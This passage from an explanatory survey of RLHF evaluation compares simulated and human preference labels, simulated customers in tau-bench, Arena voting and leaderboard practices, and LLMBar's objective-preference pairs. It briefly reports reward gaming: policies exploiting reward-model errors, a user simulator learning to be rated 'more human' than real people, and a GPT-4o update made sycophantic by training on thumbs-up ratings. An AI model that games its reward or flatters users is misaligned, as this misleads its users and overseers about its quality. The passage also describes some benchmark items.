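The third column shows how often a new label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The calculated figure is based on the 65% agreement before flipping: 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5%.

Agreement with people, realistic training behaviour and usefulness as training data are therefore separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The labels that best reproduced what goes wrong in training on human labels were the worst to train on, which Dubois and colleagues call a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Noise makes human labels harder to learn from, so simulated labels that include this noise are harder to learn from too. Consistent labels are the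 better choice for training a good model, but testing which method will cope with human labels requires some of their inconsistency.

When the researchers removed the label flips but kept all 13 simulated annotators, overoptimization disappeared, so varied prompts alone were not enough to produce it. They tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. Since they tuned the simulator until it showed overoptimization, this result is not independent evidence that the simulator is faithful. The final noise level is also somewhat above the human one.

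Overoptimization does not require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues found it with labels that always followed the gold score. The consistent GPT-4 labels may have delayed the decline past the 1,024 samples that Dubois and colleagues tried, rather than prevented it.

Rankings of training methods carried over from simulated to human feedback better than hyperparameters did. The best KL coefficient for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute the gap to the different scales of the learned rewards. A researcher who used the simulated value in a human experiment would penalise the policy too little for moving away from its starting model.

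The validation also covers only simple requests with a single answer, one 7-billion-parameter starting model, and a small group of crowdworkers. The simulator was much stronger than the policies, but a laboratory training a frontier model has no stronger model to simulate its crowdworkers.

### Synthetic labels and people in a control task

Simulated robotics is another case where agreement does not predict training results. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Like the perfect teacher in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, their synthetic labeller always chose the clip with the higher hand-written reward. Metcalf and colleagues compared its labels with the majority vote of 50 people on each pair of clips, which tests whether a preference defined by a formula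 also imitates human preferences well.

In the first round of feedback, the human and synthetic labellers saw the same clips, mostly of random flailing. Training briefly on the human labels produced better policies than training briefly on the synthetic ones, even though the hand-written reward was the measure of success. On the walking task, for example, policies trained on human labels earned 87% as much reward as a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 69% for policies trained on synthetic labels.

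The two kinds of policy performed almost identically until the last of ten rounds of feedback, at step 190,000, and then diverged, as the table shows. Each number in the table is a fraction of the reward earned by a policy trained directly on the hand-written formula.

| Steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
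| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues explain that people find it harder to choose between clips once both look nearly right. The policies may also have exploited errors in the reward model, since they trained against it for another 310,000 steps after the last round, when it received no more corrections.

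Human and synthetic labels matched more often in some tasks and rounds than in others, but Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform similarly even when the labels don't match closely. Keeping only the pairs on which people strongly agreed with each other didn't noticeably improve the policies.

The late gap partly reflects the choice of measure. Synthetic labels come from the same formula that scores the final policy, while people judged whether the figure looked as if it was walking. Their labels didn't always produce a walk, since the "walking" policy trained on them actually runs, with both feet leaving the ground. Still, a person who prefers a more natural gait to a higher-scoring one would lose points under this measure for that preference.

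Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and test their components. This goes further than their experiment supports, because they trained the same learning method on synthetic and human labels. The experiment shows when the two kinds of label produce similar policies, but only a comparison of several methods, as in AlpacaFarm, can show whether they produce the same ranking of methods.

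### Simulated customers

When evaluating a single answer, the simulation only has to replace the rater, but in a longer conversation it also has to replace the user. Stored human messages no longer fit once a new policy replies differently, so researchers usually prompt another language model to play the user.

Tau-bench is a common test bed with 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The model under test, called the agent, can look up and change records but must follow company rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

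Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%.

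The transcripts suggest why. When playing the customer, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. It was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. On a task about returning an air purifier, one person typed just a name and postcode, had to answer again after an authentication error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o finished the same task in three turns, writing in complete sentences and answering the agent's next question before it was asked. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, while simulators more often apologised and suggested something else. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for the agent.

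They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in each kind of behaviour. For a rate such as politeness, the score is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's rates, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. With GPT-4o at 49.0% and people at 15.3%, that gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. An overall index averages the scores for four groups of behaviour and two further measures, covering task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Except among OpenAI's GPT models, a simulator's general capability didn't reliably predict how closely it matched human behaviour.

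As with AlpacaFarm's annotators, simulated users that resembled people in one respect didn't necessarily resemble them in another. GPT-4o had one of the least human communication styles, but the agent's success rates with it were close to those with people. After the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

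Simulated users also rate agents more favorably than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A policy trained to maximize this evaluator's ratings could score highly on interactions that real customers find robotic.

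The human baseline came from participants paid to act out a task, and a person who has really lost a booking may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations it classified as badly acted. In a check, it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had judged acceptable. If the discarded conversations were messier than the rest, the gap between people and simulators is larger than reported.

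The success rates measure how often the databases match, not how often customers are satisfied. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, including some where the agent correctly refused a request that company policy didn't allow.

### Different customers, different errors

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whose behaviour a simulator resembles. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tau-bench shopping tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. To select the 18, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from zero to five out of five.

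The US participants included White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error in the table is the gap between success with the simulator and success with that group, averaged across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
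| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two US dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Because they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The widest gap, 19 points among people aged 55 and over, is based on only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

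A benchmark with one simulator gives a single success rate for all users. In this study, the six difficulty levels run from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average is 50% by design. This is almost exactly the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points higher than its rate with AAVE speakers. A policy could improve for one group and get worse for the other without changing its simulated score.

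The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A paper that changed simulators between its baseline and its new method could therefore report a gain of about nine points that came entirely from the simulator.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the causes of failure differed. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the failures with people. Human customers were more often at fault, for example because they misunderstood the task or followed only part of the instructions. Developers who study only simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution errors and see less of how it handles a confused customer.

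The two studies differ on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators overestimate the agent's performance. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation overestimates success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimates it on the hardest ones. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with US participants.

Some of that underestimate probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). Such a task would land in the 0% group by bad luck, and the agent would do better with the next set of customers, human or simulated. Running the simulator again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap is luck. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by average success across all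 their simulators.

The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain by luck, since the success rate was 60% with the simulator and 39% with US participants. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap. The studies' average results are closer than they first appear, because the agent in *Lost in Simulation* also did worse overall with US participants (45.2%) than with the simulator (50%). Neither result supports a fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every simulated score.

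For research on training methods, an error in the success rate matters less than an error in the ranking of policies. If every policy scored ten points higher with simulated customers, the ranking would stay the same, but such a uniform shift is unlikely when policies have different strengths. For example, if a new RLHF method taught a policy to ask good clarifying questions, simulated customers who gave every detail in their first message would hide the improvement. Both studies used a single agent to compare simulators with people, so they couldn't test whether simulators and people would rank several agents alike. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

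### Training better simulated users

The easiest remedy, asking a simulator to act more like a person, has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-affected groups. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fuller prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its task success moved further from the human rate.

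Simulators trained on human conversations seem more promising than ordinary assistants, which have learned to be more helpful and articulate than many real users, but they can still make an agent fail more often by playing the user badly. Agents had lower success rates with all four specially trained simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, and one simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

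In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from a particular person's. The judge, a larger language model, sees that person's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one simulated. It rates which reply is more likely to be real on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher ratings favour the simulated one. The reward stops increasing at a rating of 5, because in early experiments the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

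The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. On chatbot conversations, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time, against 49% for a version that had only been fine-tuned on human messages. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. If the aim is to be indistinguishable from a human, the ideal is 50%, though Wang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better. By the 50% standard, plain fine-tuning was already good enough on chat, and 57% may be slightly too high. The test also shows only one reply at a time. A simulator whose every message looks human could still be too patient over ten turns, and that affects an agent's success rate more than whether each message looks human.

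*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that acts as both user and rater. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether it intends to complain. The researchers trained it on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The users had not recorded their thoughts, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations.

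Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with real ones from 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, which the participants themselves had rated. The rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators, depending on model size, and 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The trained simulators had a clear advantage at the two smaller sizes but not at the largest. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

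Again, the best rater wrote less realistic messages, in this case the least human of all the versions the researchers compared. They had trained this version to produce only ratings as its hidden assessment. Those ratings correlated better with the inferred ones, and the model was better at complaining when real users had complained.

Finally, they used the simulators to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on a checklist for real user requests before training, and 41.4% after training with the full simulator and the simulator's ratings as the reward. It met 39.8% when an ordinary prompted model played the user and a separate model judge supplied the reward. Letting the simulator supply the reward also cut the computation by more than half. That advantage is better established than the 1.6-point difference in quality, because the reported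 spread for quality covers repeated sampling from the trained assistants but not repeated training runs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the final checklists. The full simulator was trained using Gemini's judgments of user satisfaction, while the prompted one was not, so some of the full simulator's small lead may come from preferences it shares with the grader. Naous and colleagues would need to have people use the trained assistants to find out.

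## Natural test sets: real requests and human votes

A dataset can have real requests or human judgments without having both. Conversation logs contain real requests but usually no human votes, while AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers judged answers to instructions that a language model had written. People also show what they think of an answer in ordinary conversation, without voting.

### Prompts, votes and signals

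WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT, is a source of natural prompts. It includes 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. To test a new policy on these prompts, researchers still need to generate the policy's answers and have a judge evaluate them.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, supplies human votes as well as prompts. RLHF researchers can test a reward model on its stored answers and votes, or test a policy by entering it on the live site. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied a public release of 140,000 text conversations, so anyone can do the reward model test.

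*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for judgments that WildChat's users gave without being asked. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582, together at most 12.8% of the total. Users in the remaining conversations may have been content or may have given up.

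GPT-4's classifications agreed moderately well with those of human experts, about as well as people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

A user's complaint shows that an answer was bad but doesn't provide a better one, so Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want and gave that summary to a model as instructions for writing a new answer. In one version of the dataset, the rejected answer is the one the user complained about. In the other, a smaller model writes both answers. Users didn't see the "preferred" answer in either version, so WildFeedback's 20,281 examples combine natural prompts and complaints with simulated preferences.

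The summaries seem to contain information that a judge would otherwise lack. When GPT-4 compared the two answers without the summary, it often chose the one written without regard to the user's wishes. With the summary as a checklist, it chose the preferred answer in more than 70% of the pairs that GPT-4 had written, but in only about half of those from smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check.

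Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks with tools, using signals from ordinary work such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. Such signals are hard to define, as Arena's steerability measure shows. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge.

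### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena can vote for one of the two answers, declare a tie, or press a button marked "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count.

Arena fits one Bradley-Terry score per chatbot to the anonymous votes. It displays the scores on the scale of the Elo system from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

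P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. Only the gaps between ratings matter, as with a reward model's scores, so a rating shows how a model compares with others, not whether its answers are good.

Arena has shown new and leading models more often than others, and retired models stop collecting votes. To keep this from skewing the scores, Arena gives less weight to battles between models that appear frequently. The weighting widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so two models with different scores can share a rank.

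Arena also removes some votes before fitting the scores. In July 2025 it reported that limiting heavily repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that prompts meant to reveal a model's identity accounted for less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has excluded voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree about which answer is better, so even a perfect reward model will fail to predict some of their votes. The highest accuracy it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

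Suppose that two raters, judging independently, agree on 66% of pairs and that all pairs are equally hard. Let p be the chance that a rater picks the answer most people prefer. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.66

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.66 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.566) / 2 = 0.78

Each rater picks the majority answer about 78% of the time, so a reward model that always picks the majority answer will match a single rater's vote only about 78% of the time. A model that scores 74% on a test scored against single votes is therefore close to the best achievable result.

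Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. In the most extreme case, raters would be unanimous on 32% of pairs and vote at random on the rest. They would still agree on 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 66% of pairs, but the ceiling would also be 66%, because no model can predict random votes better than chance. An agreement rate of 66% therefore puts the ceiling between 66% and 78%, unless the reward model is given the voter's identity and can predict that person's taste.

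The result depends on which agreement rate goes into the formula. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also agreed 66% of the time, but with the majority of three other people, which is more reliable than one person's judgment. If those pairs are equally hard, a crowdworker picks the majority answer about 74% of the time. For InstructGPT, the 72.6% agreement between two labelers gives a ceiling of at most 84%, so the reward model's 72.4% accuracy could still be about 11 points below the ceiling.

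Researchers can raise the ceiling by collecting several votes per pair. If each rater picks the majority answer 78% of the time, a majority vote of five raters picks it about 93% of the time. A text conversation on Arena normally gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so researchers can't calculate agreement between raters from the votes alone.

Chiang and colleagues checked the reliability of Arena's votes by having graduate students judge a sample of battles again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Two students agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of battles, depending on the models, and with Arena's visitors on 73% to 83%. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B, but 87% and 89% of the two students' votes.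 The models in these battles were unevenly matched, and agreement is probably lower when the answers are close in quality.

When two policies are compared, noise in the votes shrinks the better policy's lead but doesn't reverse it, provided the errors don't favour one side. Suppose most people prefer a new policy's answers on 60% of prompts, and each voter picks the majority answer 78% of the time. The new policy will win 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about 56% of votes. Its lead over 50% falls from ten points to less than six, and detecting it takes about three times as many votes. Voters who overlook factual errors, however, favour the model that makes more of them, and collecting more votes doesn't correct that bias.

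### Unstable ratings and rising standards

The calculation also assumes that people have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and they call these answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

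Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model answers from 0 to 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored very similar content, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54.

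The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected these repeats for their large differences, so the 57% doesn't measure how many of PRISM's ratings are meaningless. About 80% of the similar pairs differed by less than 15 points, but the paper reports that the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent annotators supplied far more pairs.

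The researchers count an inconsistency as a non-attitude if nothing in the exchange gives a reason for a preference. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

Researchers building a test set should show some raters the same item twice, on different days, because even a reward model fitted to each person can't predict their choices well if they often reverse them. Raters should also be able to report having no preference, and comparing two versions of a greeting is of little use in a test set. Votes between two answers may be more stable than PRISM's scores, because a voter on Arena sees both answers together, while someone scoring a greeting has to remember what 50 meant last time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They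 leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

Arena's own records support the distinction between scores and comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

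Voters became harder to satisfy, but in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner didn't change. The rise in dissatisfaction also appeared among votes from the same network address, so a changing crowd doesn't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues had tags for prompt features such as difficulty and language but not the prompts' text, so harder prompts may explain some of the rise despite their controls.

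In RLHF data, an "acceptable" label from 2023 may not mean the same thing as one from 2024, while a preference between two answers stays more reliable over time. Researchers who need absolute labels can have people judge a few unchanged models in each period and measure the shift. Correcting each model's trend with data from other models reduced the trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Who votes, and on what

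Arena's visitors select themselves. Chiang and colleagues expected most to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Arena's *FAQ* now describes a wider community that includes students, developers and everyday users.

Many prompts are also so easy that good models answer them about equally well. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. An RLHF method that improves reasoning may therefore hardly change a model's overall rating.

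In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. It separates models more sharply but doesn't represent what visitors usually ask. Since May 2026 the main leaderboards have also counted votes from some ordinary chats that Arena converts into battles partway through. These chats add longer and harder prompts, but also two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the one the voter had been talking to.

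When two answers are both adequate, presentation can decide the vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes Arena's response, known as style control. It adds measures of length and markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The fit estimates γ, the effect of style, together with the scores. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's longer and more heavily formatted answers add 0.3 to its log odds of winning. A will win 57% of votes and, without style control, lead by about 52 points on Arena's scale. With style control, the style term accounts for the 0.3 and the two models get equal scores. When LMSYS applied the method, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

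But nobody assigned answer lengths at random, so longer answers may win because they contain more useful detail. In that case, style control removes credit the model deserved. Arena later added controls for emoji and sentiment, and acknowledged that a positive tone may go with better answers. The effect of style also differs between tasks, and in August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default on its web search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

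Style control can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. A policy trained on Arena votes could learn to win by flattery, and its rating would rise with or without a control for length. Researchers who report a style-controlled result should also report the uncontrolled one, because a large gap between them suggests that the new method changed how answers look.

### Private tests and published winners

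A leaderboard can also mislead if developers choose which of their results appear on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The developers could then publish the score of the variant they preferred. The researchers disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena.

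Publishing only the best score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good, because each rating contains some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The intervals, about 20 points on either side, overlapped. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes the higher number still benefits from that noise. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

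The two sides disagree about how much this matters. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report that a simulated developer gained about 100 points by testing ten variants. In another part, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of 11 points, which would fall to zero as new votes arrive.

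Collecting new votes on the chosen variant removes the effect of luck, but if the variants really differ, a developer still gains by choosing the one that Arena's visitors like most. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely those visitors resemble the people who will use the model.

Access to the data may give some developers a further advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. ArenaHard uses a model to judge responses to 500 fixed prompts, and Arena pointed out that the result doesn't establish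 that the gain would be the same with human voters.

The dispute over Llama 4 involved an Arena entry that differed from the released model. In April 2025 this entry, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it as experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they would get. The public model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

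Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the site and changed its policy. Even if the votes measured the experimental model accurately, they were not evidence about the model that people could download.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, addresses part of the problem. If a developer publishes a score before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Arena marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw models. Singh and colleagues had called for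 a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, for example three. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

RLHF researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they try twenty settings and report the one with the highest human win rate, which may be high partly by luck. They can correct for this by collecting a second set of votes on the chosen policy alone.

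### The case for natural data

Despite these problems, natural data is the only kind that samples what people ask and want without relying on a researcher's model of it. Researchers have to describe a simulated rater's preferences or decide which facts a checkable task should test, and the test set omits whatever they overlook. For example, when GPT-4o and people played the same customers, GPT-4o rarely sent the terse messages that people did. Arena's voters became pickier between May 2023 and August 2024, while a simulated rater with fixed prompts and weights would have applied the same standards throughout.

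This argument applies only to the people in the sample and what they want when they react. Users may reward an answer that serves them badly. In 2025, OpenAI found that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make a GPT-4o update sycophantic.

Few RLHF researchers can put their own LLMs on Arena's leaderboard. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy, restricts the leaderboard to first-party foundation models that the public can use, which probably excludes a student's fine-tuned checkpoint. Each entry also needs at least 1,000 votes. Researchers have used Arena to compare LLMs trained with nine different reward models, but they needed access to the platform to do this.

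A cheaper option is to take prompts from WildChat or Arena's public releases, have each policy write new answers, and pay several people to judge each pair. This gives natural prompts and human votes, but the voters aren't the people who wrote the prompts. The user complaints in WildFeedback can help raters because they provide some of the context missing from the first message.

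## Objective-preference test sets

People sometimes vote for answers whose errors they missed. Researchers can test whether a reward model or judge recognises the better answer, and not just the more popular one, by keeping only pairs in which a checkable fact determines which answer is better.

### What makes a preference objective

Each item in LLMBar has an instruction, two outputs and a label for the output that is objectively better. The only criterion is instruction following, which Zeng and colleagues define as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and meeting its requirements, so a warm tone or a neat layout does not count in an output's favor.

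A preference is objective relative to a criterion if competent people who accept the criterion and know the relevant facts would all pick the same answer. For example, people who accept word count as the criterion can count the words and will agree. The criterion itself is a choice, because no fact can prove a customer wrong for caring more about a friendly tone than an exact word count.

Many pairs in ordinary preference data fail this test. In one AlpacaFarm example, the instruction was to write a question with a yes-or-no answer. The two outputs were a question about whether the reader had eaten lunch and a question about whether they had attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction, yet the dataset labels the lunch question as better. Zeng and colleagues discarded the pair.

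To check the labels, co-authors who hadn't curated the set judged 80 items, with two judging each item. The two agreed on 94% of items (18 of 20 in the Natural subset and 57 of 60 in the Adversarial one). By the noise-ceiling formula, a perfect evaluator could match a single annotator 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 78% when raters agree on 66% of pairs. Agreement was higher partly because the co-authors only had to say which output followed the instruction better, not which was better overall. The sample was also small, and with 18 agreements out of 20, the true rate for the Natural subset could be as low as 70%.

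### One pair from prompt to label

LLMBar has 419 pairs of outputs. In one of the 100 Natural pairs, the instruction to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" was ambiguous, so Zeng and colleagues changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion. They also replaced one of the outputs with "Covered with snow were the trees", the correct answer to the revised instruction.

In the 319 Adversarial pairs, the worse output tends to look better. In 134 of them, it answers a similar instruction from the same dataset, and in another 92 it answers a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote. For 47 more, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful output that looked helpful, and the researchers made the remaining 46 pairs by hand.

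One of the 134 started from the instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4. The researchers searched the dataset for the most similar instruction that was still different enough, and found one asking how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A weak 7-billion-parameter model answered the original instruction with "144". The dataset's answer to the other instruction explained the general formula, 6s². The provisional label marked "144" as the better output because it was a response to the original instruction.

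The researchers then showed the pair to four ChatGPT-based evaluators in both orders, which produced eight verdicts. They dropped any pair for which most verdicts matched the provisional label. This pair remained, so they checked it by hand and found that 144 was wrong, because the area is 6 × 4² = 96. They replaced the output with "96" and kept the label.

Without the manual check, the label would have marked a wrong number as the better answer. The correction also makes the pair easier than it was when it passed the filter, since the evaluators may have rejected 144 for being wrong.

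The table shows how often evaluators from 2023 picked the right output. Random guessing would score 50%. The Adversarial figures are averages over the four kinds of pair.

| Evaluator | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |
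| AlpacaFarm reward model, simulated labels | 68.0% | 31.1% |

ChatGPT's score of 32% is partly an artefact of the filter, which removed pairs that ChatGPT got right. The 38% for the reward model trained on human labels is harder to explain that way. A policy trained against that model would often get a higher reward for a polished answer to the wrong question than for a plain answer to the right one.

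### Five ways to make a pair

LLMBar relies heavily on its makers' judgment of each pair, but other benchmarks use more automatic methods. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from difficult questions with known answers, samples several answers to each from GPT-4o, and pairs a right one with a wrong one. For the chat questions in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o to put factual errors into its own correct answers, then had people check that the errors were there.

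| Method | Where researchers use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
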